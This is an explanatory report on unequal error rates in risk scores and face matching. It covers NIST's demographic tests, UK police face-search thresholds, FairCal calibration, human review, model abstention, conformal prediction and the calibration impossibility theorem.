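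In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The ruling did not depend on whether the scores were accurate, so even a score calibrated for both citizens and non-citizens could have broken the law.

Most of the damage came from what officials did after selecting a family. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and often demanded that they repay an entire year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Many families fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Better scores would have changed which families the authority checked, but parents who made small mistakes would still have faced the same demands.

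## What do unequal scores do in face matching and identity checks?

Benefits agencies, banks and border forces use face matching to confirm that people are who they say they are. Police use it to identify people in photographs. In both cases, the software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. If scores are higher for some groups, the same threshold produces more false matches in those groups.

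### From two photographs to a decision

A face matcher scores two photographs by comparing the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from the faces. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the network has usually been trained on photographs of people other than those it compares. From those photographs it learned which features distinguish one person from another. Each developer picks its own scale, so a score of 0.8 from one product cannot be compared with a score of 0.8 from another.

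*Verification* checks whether a person matches the one identity they claim, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. It can let an impostor in (a false match) or keep the right person out (a false non-match). A *search* compares one photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the person is not in the database, anyone the search returns is a false positive.

Some police searches have no threshold and always return a fixed number of faces, say 50. A search for someone who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, whatever group the person belongs to. The false positive rate is therefore the same for every group, and the outcome depends on how well officers check the list.

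Most other systems use one fixed threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that adjust the threshold for each group until all groups have the same false match rate, then compare only the false non-matches. Nobody runs a real system that way, and the adjustment hides differences in false matches, which are the larger problem.

### How a small shift multiplies false matches

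Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a normal curve, and the operator sets the threshold so that one such pair in 10,000 counts as a match. The threshold is then 3.72 standard deviations above the average. If another group's curve sits half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only 3.22 standard deviations above that group's average, and about 6 pairs in 10,000 count as matches. With a shift of one standard deviation, about 33 do.

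The multiple depends on how strict the threshold is:

| False match rate in the first group | Rate in a group shifted by half a standard deviation | Rate in a group shifted by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 times as high | 9 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 times as high | 33 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 times as high | 87 times as high |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates, because a normal curve falls faster further from its center. If one group's rate is 1 in 10,000, the other group's scores need to be only 1.4 standard deviations higher for its rate to be a hundred times as high. The software may also separate true from false pairs equally well in both groups, in which case comparing their AUCs would not reveal the shift.

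In a search, each comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose a database holds 100,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, and the false match rate is one in a million. If the person is not in the database, the search has about a 10% chance of returning a false match. If the group's scores were half a standard deviation higher, the chance would be 65%. These figures assume that the software compares the photograph with each entry independently, which not all search products do.

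### One score, several probabilities

To find out how likely it is that a given score indicates a true match, we need Bayes' rule. Write g(s) for how often pairs of the same person get score s, h(s) for how often pairs of different people get it, and π for the share of compared pairs that are true matches. Then

P(same person | s) = π g(s) / (π g(s) + (1 − π) h(s)).

A shifted curve changes h(s). Suppose true matches average 6 on the scale above, with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair scores 4, just over the threshold of 3.72:

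| Curve for pairs of different people | Probability of a true match if half of all pairs are true matches | If one pair in 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | 99.8% | 80% |
| Shifted up by half a standard deviation | 98% | 38% |
| Shifted up by one standard deviation | 92% | 11% |

At a passport gate, where nearly all travellers carry their own passport, the shift in scores hardly changes how likely a match is to be correct. Where true matches are rare, the same score can be good evidence of a match for one group and weak evidence for another. This difference would be even larger if true matches in the group with shifted scores also scored higher, because a score of 4 would then be unusually low for a true match.

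### What NIST has measured

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshots recorded race, so for the rest the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

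False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men in every dataset, though the difference by sex was smaller than the difference by race. Children and elderly people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

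False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three, and the pattern differed from one algorithm to another.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect these rates and that no group's faces are inherently hard to tell apart. A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues expect the most accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make far fewer errors.

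The study also corrected a common mistake in articles about biased face recognition. Many of them cite two studies of software that guessed people's *gender* from photographs and did badly on Black women. That software sorts faces into categories without comparing one face to another, so its errors don't measure how often a face matcher confuses two people.

These results are now seven years old, but NIST still tests new algorithms. For the demographic tables on its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. This test is harder than comparing random strangers, and it realistically simulates an impostor who picks a victim of roughly the same description.

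The gaps can still be very large. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times the rate for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe.

That ratio compares the worst and best of the 50 groups in NIST's tables (five regions, five age bands and two sexes), so it will look more dramatic than a comparison of two typical groups. It also doesn't measure how common the errors are. If the best group's rate were one in a million, the worst group's would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching a large database. NIST also publishes the ratio of the worst group to the average and several measures of overall spread, which are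 better guides to how uneven an algorithm is.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that NIST's 2026 results had new leaders but that the differences between demographic groups remained.

### Bad photographs and similar faces

False matches and false non-matches have different causes. A false non-match happens when two photographs of one person look too different, often because the photography is poor. NIST's examples are a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera that photographs very tall or short people's faces at an angle because nobody adjusts it for their height.

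In the 2019 study, Black and White people had the lowest false negative rates on mugshots, which police take with a standard lighting setup. But on border photographs, which are taken in a hurry, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Better cameras and lighting could therefore remove much of the gap in false negatives at the border without any change to the software.

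Better cameras cannot eliminate false matches, because the software can score two different people's faces as similar even when the photographs are perfect. If the training data includes few faces from a group, the network may give pairs of different people in that group scores that are too high, because it has been trained on fewer examples of how they differ.

### The Police National Database

British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns a list of similar faces. Officers are supposed to treat the results as leads and look for other evidence.

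For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's software with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. They searched for each volunteer in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The database included the volunteer in some searches but not in others.

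With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Its ranking was almost perfect for every group, so a test of ranking alone would have found nothing wrong. The differences appeared when the researchers set thresholds and searched for people who were not there:

| Threshold | True matches found, all groups | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
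|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures roughly follow the pattern the normal curves predict. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio of the false positive rate for Black people to the rate for White people grows from 4 to about 140, while the absolute gap between the two rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.

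The last ratio is unreliable because a rate of 0.04% in a test this size is about one false positive, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points. But the gap between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be chance, and the results at 0.75 give a steadier estimate of roughly tenfold.

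The errors for Black people also differ between men and women. At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and 10% of the Black women. At 0.80, it wrongly returned someone in 0.4% of searches for Black men and 9.9% of searches for Black women. This pattern would be expected if Black women's scores run higher than Black men's for both true and false pairs, although the difference in missed matches narrowly failed to reach statistical significance. Combining men and women makes both errors look common among all Black people, when missed matches are mostly a problem for men and false matches mostly a problem for women.

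The real system may perform worse than it did in the test, even at thresholds that worked well there. Security cameras take poorer pictures than the volunteers' phones did, and the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database. Black women probably make up a much smaller share of the police database, since they were a sixth of the test database but only 1% of the arrests that the researchers used for comparison. But even 1% of the police database's 19 million photographs would be 190,000 photographs of Black women, more than six times as many as in the test.

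### Who a false match affects

A false non-match at a passport gate affects the traveler at the camera, while a false positive in a police search affects someone in the database who had nothing to do with the crime and doesn't know the search took place. Most of the faces a search returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the image, so when a system gives higher match scores to photos of different Black women, a search for one Black woman puts others on the list.

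The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear at the top of the list if the people that police search for resembled the people they arrest. This table covers searches for people who are not in the database, at a threshold of 0.70. It compares each group's share of those searches, calculated from the arrest figures, with its share of the wrong people returned:

| | Share of people searched for | Share of wrong people returned first |
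|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the totals, because Black women make up 37% of the people wrongly matched when searches cover all groups equally, but 9% when searches have the same demographic mix as arrests. That 9% is still about nine times their share of the searches. Part of the excess comes from the test database, which had as many Black women as White men.

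### The threshold that police forces rejected

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024. According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic now produced few leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

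The forces had reason to worry, since a missed lead can leave an offender free, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads they lost. In the laboratory's test, the software still found 92% of true matches at a threshold of 0.90. If the police images had been as good as the laboratory's, most of the possible matches they lost would have been false. Poor images would have lowered the scores of true matches, so many of those would have been lost too. To find out which happened, the police would need to know how many of the lost matches had led to the right person.

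A threshold of 0.85, between the two, might also have worked. On the test photographs, it found 97% of true matches and cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system uses, but the Home Office says the police setting finds a true match in more than 99% of searches for people who are in the database. The laboratory recorded rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differed most. According to CaraComp, police inspectors later counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That also suggests a low threshold, though the figure may include searches of other databases.

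Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The data regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

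### The replacement and the inspection

Police used an outdated version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm from Idemia.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every true match and made no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups.

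Differences did appear outside that range. At a much lower threshold, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people over 41. At a much higher one, the algorithm found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. The groups' scores therefore differ, but the lowest true match scored so far above the highest false one that a threshold between them avoided both false matches and missed matches in this test. That range would narrow with poorer images, which would lower true match scores, and with a larger database, which would raise the highest false match scores. The test does not show whether any of the range would remain in police use.

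The threshold will therefore matter as much as the algorithm. The Home Office says it will use the results to help choose the settings for its new matching service.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026, but it is unclear whether the algorithm has gone into use. *New inquiry* (2026), a late November announcement from Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, says that the government has abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database, but does not say whether this affects face matching.

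The police inspectorate reported that same month that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised a new law and an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

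### Proving identity from home

Many public services let people prove their identity online. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the software compares the two faces. Because this is verification, the error that most harms honest applicants is a false non-match, which may deny them a service they are entitled to.

False non-matches are more likely when applicants photograph themselves, because they use their own phones in whatever light they have, and the picture on the document may be small or years old. If a phone underexposes dark skin, the photograph can cause a gap between groups even if the matcher would be equally accurate for each group with good portraits.

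Grother and colleagues note that a second attempt usually corrects a false rejection when people cooperate with the system. How much it helps depends on why the first attempt failed. Suppose the software rejects 2% of honest applicants in one group and 5% in another, a difference within the range that NIST found. With 100,000 honest applicants in each group, that is 2,000 and 5,000 people. If the attempts fail independently, a retry reduces these numbers to 40 and 250. If the cause is an old document or a bad camera, the second attempt fails for the same reason and the numbers hardly change. People without a better phone or a newer document would then need another way to prove who they are.

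A rejection can also lead an agency to suspect fraud. Suppose 1% of applications in each group come from impostors and the software rejects them all. Honest people then make up 66% of rejected applicants in the group with a 2% false non-match rate and 83% in the group with a 5% rate. An agency that treats every rejection as equally suspicious will be wrong more often about the second group.

The agency could lower the threshold to let more honest people through, but this would let in more impostors. The easiest people to impersonate would be those in groups whose scores run high even when the two photos show different people. They may pass the check easily themselves but face a higher risk of someone else claiming benefits in their name.

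### Calibration without group labels

Converting every similarity score to a probability in the same way doesn't solve the problem. If a higher score always gives a higher probability, a threshold on the probability accepts exactly the same pairs as some threshold on the score, so the error rates in each group stay the same.

Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2022), in *FairCal*, proposed using more than the score. A matcher's list of numbers for a face contains information about what the face looks like, and similar faces have similar lists. FairCal works in three steps:

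1. A standard clustering method sorts the faces in a calibration set into clusters of similar lists. It doesn't use race, sex or any other label.
2. For each cluster, the method takes the pairs with at least one face in it and learns how often each score indicates a true match.
3. A new pair gets the probability for its cluster. If its two faces fall in different clusters, the method averages the two clusters' probabilities, with more weight on the cluster that has more pairs.

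If scores run high for one cluster of faces, FairCal converts a given score to a lower probability in that cluster than in others. A single probability threshold therefore corresponds to a different score threshold in each cluster. The face-matching network doesn't change, so an operator can add FairCal to a product bought from someone else.

In one test, at an overall false positive rate of 5%, the original software was 15 times as likely to falsely match two Black people as two White people. FairCal cut this to 1.2 times and made the software more accurate overall. The best earlier method that did not change the network cut it to 1.7 times. Some of these earlier methods trained an extra network to remove information about gender, which made matching less accurate. Another equalised false positive rates across clusters but had to be redone whenever the operator wanted a different overall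 rate.

Salvador and colleagues aimed for calibration and equal false positive rates, and gave up on equal false negative rates. They argue that in policing a false match does more harm than a missed one. That choice is harder to defend for remote identity checks, where a missed match locks someone out. They also suggest that calibrated scores automatically give equal false positive rates, but this is true only if the groups have similar shares of matching pairs and the software separates matching from non-matching pairs about equally well in each group.

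The 5% rate is also far looser than most real systems allow. NIST's demographic tables use a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, and the ratio of false match rates between groups tends to grow as the threshold tightens. Calibrating at such a strict threshold takes far more data. A million pairs of different people would produce only about 30 false matches, and FairCal needs enough false matches in every cluster.

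Researchers are still trying to make a similarity score mean the same thing for every group, which was FairCal's goal. Brown and Russell published an adaptive calibration method for this purpose in 2026.

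## Do human review and model abstention correct the errors?

Organisations that use scores often respond to criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, or that the model refers uncertain cases to a person. Both safeguards can correct some errors, but they tend to miss people whose risk the model understates.

### What a reviewer never sees

Staff usually review only the cases that a model flags. Take the invented groups A and B again, which have the same risks, although the model understates everyone's risk in B by 30%. Suppose a perfect reviewer checks everyone above the 20% threshold and clears those who do not have the outcome:

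| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before review | 275 | 50 |
| False alarms after review | 0 | 0 |
| Missed cases, before and after review | 30 | 105 |
| Total cost before review (a missed case counts as 4) | 395 | 470 |
| Total cost after review | 120 | 420 |

Review helps both groups but helps A much more, so the difference in cost grows from 75 to 300. The 105 missed cases in B never reach the reviewer. An agency could find some of them by also reviewing a random sample, as DWP does.

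### How people use a score

Human reviewers make mistakes, and seeing a score can add to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment in which people's decisions moved closer to the score they were shown. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The overview also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. DWP avoids this problem by hiding the score from its caseworkers.

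Overriding a model does not always improve the decision. A policy brief by Walter (2023) cites research showing that judges often overrule risk recommendations in ways that harm defendants. If they had followed the recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to jail, with no loss to public safety.

Reviewers can create a disparity that the model did not have if they correct its errors more often for one group than for another. If a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and a reviewer clears 60 in the first group but only 30 in the second, then 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second remain wrongly flagged.

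In a European Commission experiment, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. When they ignored it, they tended to follow their own preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable, according to EU Policy Lab (2024). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

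*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that the job candidates recruiters picked from an AI's recommendations were more gender-balanced than the recommendations themselves. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 for gender balance, where higher scores are fairer. The recruiters' picks scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching on their own. These scores measure balance, so they do not show whether the recruiters corrected the AI's mistakes about individual candidates.

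Explanations may help reviewers notice bias. Walter describes an experiment in which more people identified a biased algorithm after reading a simple explanation of it. In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias, but acknowledge that a real model might influence people differently.

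Evaluating a model separately from the people who use it is risky, because a design choice can affect disparities differently when a biased person, rather than the model, makes the final decision (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*).

### Calibrated confidence can still mislead its users

A person who sees a model's confidence combines it with their own judgement. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 70% chance of being ill. A doctor suspects illness in 100 of them, and 60 of those are ill. The doctor doubts it in the rest, but 80 of those are ill. The model is calibrated, because 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%, are ill. But if the doctor treats only patients whom both the doctor and the model consider ill, the group more likely to be ill goes untreated.

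*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes a remedy called human alignment, which means that among cases with the same model confidence, the outcome should be more likely when the person is more confident. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with a guessing game and found that the degree of alignment affected how useful the AI's help was.

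Even human alignment does not guarantee that all of a model's users benefit equally. *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proves this for users whose confidence is not equally reliable. Suppose experts who feel 90% sure are right 90% of the time, while novices who feel 90% sure are right 70% of the time. Even if both see the same model confidence, the probability that they are right can differ. A rule for combining the user's confidence with the model's that suits experts may therefore mislead novices.

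The paper's solution is to adjust the model's confidence for each group of users. On four tasks, this narrowed the difference in benefit between groups without reducing the overall benefit.

The groups here consist of users, such as people with and without a postgraduate degree, not patients or claimants. The result could still affect the people being judged if less experienced staff handle more cases from one demographic group.

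### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Abstention is supposed to direct human attention to the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. It works in three steps:

1. The model gives its most likely answer and its confidence in that answer.
2. The system compares the confidence with a threshold, say 80%.
3. If the confidence is at or above the threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the model abstains and a person decides.

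In the invented example, the model's confidence that people in group A with a 25% risk do not have the outcome is 75%, so a person reviews them. Its confidence is 82.5% for people in group B with the same risk, so nobody reviews them, and they are the same people the 20% threshold missed.

In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues warn that poor calibration within groups can make a model abstain more often for some groups than for others. A group with more uncertain scores may also face longer waits and depend more on the judgement of individual staff. Reviewers could instead see every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

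### When abstention widens the gap

Abstention usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that abstention can help some groups much less than others, and can make the remaining decisions less accurate for some groups.

Their analysis uses the *margin*, M, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when its answer is wrong. Confidence here is on a scale where 0 means 50% and 1 means about 88%. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below τ, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

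P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Share of cases the model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention widens the gap between the top two groups from 24 to 27 percentage points. It also makes the model less accurate for the bottom group, where its confident answers are wrong more often than its less confident ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric margins like these, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or higher and lowers it otherwise.

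Tests on five datasets showed that abstention can lower accuracy in the worst-performing group, or raise it less than in other groups. When a model predicted hair colour from photographs, the group with the lowest accuracy started below 50%, and its accuracy fell further as the model abstained more. When a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

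Each of these groups combined a true answer with another attribute, unlike an ordinary demographic group. One group in the chest X-ray data was patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device. A chest tube treats the fluid, so models can learn to rely on the tube and miss untreated patients. Everyone in this group is ill, so accuracy is the share of patients the model finds, which can easily be below 50%.

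Abstention is less likely to reduce a group's overall accuracy. If confidence is calibrated within the group, accuracy on the cases the model still decides equals its average confidence in them, which cannot fall as the confidence threshold rises. A clear fall in accuracy would therefore be evidence of miscalibration. The accuracy gap between groups can still widen even when confidence is calibrated.

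Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training models to do well on the group where they performed worst. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This method needs group labels during training, which developers may not have.

Later studies have had mixed results. In an income-prediction task, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases left false negative rates up to 40 percentage points apart, with the largest gap between White men and Black women. A method that also abstained on potentially unfair predictions narrowed the gaps but improved overall performance slightly less. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention disadvantages small subgroups.

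*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' performance and found abstention rates of 19% to 22% for every gender category. Rates were higher for older students, at 22% to 29% in school years 9 to 11, compared with 15% to 18% in years 5 to 8.

### Abstention changes the reviewer's job

Abstention can also make reviewers less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common ways of choosing which cases to send to reviewers. In the chest X-ray test, the rarer diagnosis made up 3% of the training images. When 10% of all cases were sent to reviewers, they included 38% to 48% of the cases with that diagnosis.

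The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the two types were equally common, but 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when most images were non-smooth. People may expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, so it does not show that reviewers would treat any group worse.

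*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows that a fair model and a fair reviewer can also be unfair in combination. Suppose a model and a doctor each detect half of the ill patients in group A and half in group B. If they detect different halves in group A but the same half in group B, assigning each patient to either the model or the doctor could find every ill patient in group A but at most 50% in group B.

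### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers, which tends to be larger when the model is unsure. To get sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, a developer can take 999 cases that the model was not trained on and score how poorly the correct answer fits the model's prediction in each, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as a cut-off. If it is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

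The share of sets that contain the right answer is called *coverage*. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, provided that new cases come from the same population as the 999. But it applies only to the average across all cases, so if coverage is 95% for a group that makes up 80% of cases and 70% for everyone else, overall coverage is still 90%.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested this on a survey of 4,591 American adults. They predicted how positive or negative people expected AI's impact to be, on a five-point scale, and compared 12 groups defined by race and education. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. Their best model's overall coverage was 90.5%, just above its 90% target.

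The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the group. The gap was largest for Hispanic college graduates, whose coverage was 88.7%. But coverage was lowest, at 86.7%, for Black college graduates, for whom the model was overconfident by only 5.3 points. Overconfidence therefore does not reliably predict which groups will have low coverage. One reason may be that overconfidence concerns only the model's top answer, while coverage depends on the whole set of answers.

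The standard remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group. This raised average coverage for Black graduates to 92.5% and narrowed the range of the 12 groups' averages from 5.6 to 3.8 points. But the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups within a single split grew, on average, from 13.5 to 14.7 points.

Both results can be true because separate cut-offs reduce consistent differences between groups but add random error. Some cut-offs were set using data from only about 32 people. The test samples were small too, so much of the 13.5-point gap is probably due to chance. An agency usually has only one set of data for choosing its cut-offs, so it cannot average out the random error.

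### Equal coverage or equal set sizes?

Equal coverage may not lead to equally good decisions. In experiments for *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some had no help, while others saw prediction sets designed to have ordinary 90% coverage, equal coverage for each group, or a chosen average size overall.

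The table compares how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group that benefited most and the group that benefited least. A ratio of 1 means equal benefit:

| Task and groups | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Sets with a chosen average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

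In all three tasks, the benefit varied more between groups with equal-coverage sets than with ordinary sets. This is probably because reaching 90% coverage takes larger sets for groups that are harder to predict, and a long list of possible answers helps less. In the photograph task, equalising coverage increased the largest difference in average set size between groups from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Participants who saw these sets seemed to do slightly worse on photographs of older people than participants with no help, although this could be due to chance.

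Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, based on a correlation. They did not test sets designed to be the same size for each group. Their biography task counts against the recommendation, because the sets with a chosen average size were almost exactly the same size for men and women, but the benefit was as unequal as with equal-coverage sets.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on four tasks, using language models in place of human participants. Groups benefited more equally when set sizes were more equal, and less equally when coverage was more equal. Equal-coverage sets were less fair than ordinary sets with both human participants and language models, but by different amounts. For voices, equal-coverage sets helped one gender 28% more than the other with human participants and 79% more with language models.

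The fairest method on two of the four tasks also produced large sets and improved accuracy less than the other methods. A method can therefore look fair because it helps every group only a little.

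## Do unequal error rates show that scores are miscalibrated?

Unequal error rates do not show that scores are miscalibrated. When two groups have different base rates, even perfectly calibrated scores usually produce different error rates. This follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

### How the base rate drives the false positive rate

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for precision. Of the pN people who have the outcome, the system flags a share of 1 − FNR, so

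true positives = pN × (1 − FNR).

With a precision of PPV, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the identity that Chouldechova published in her study of COMPAS:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose precision is 70% and the false negative rate is 30% in two groups of 1,000 people. The last two factors then multiply to 0.3 in both groups, and only the base rate differs:

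| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| False negatives | 150 | 60 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of cases in each. But a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. When base rates differ, precision is equal and some flags are wrong, the groups must differ in their false positive rate, their miss rate or both.

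### The impossibility theorem

The identity concerns precision at one threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every case perfectly.

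The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p.

If y is 0.7, x must be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. Two groups can have the same x and y only if those values satisfy the equation for both groups. The equation is the same for both if their base rates are equal, but if the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

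Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can all nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. However, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to meet several criteria at once, especially with more accurate models. The paper also shows that the conflict need not arise when a model predicts a quantity, such as a cost, instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

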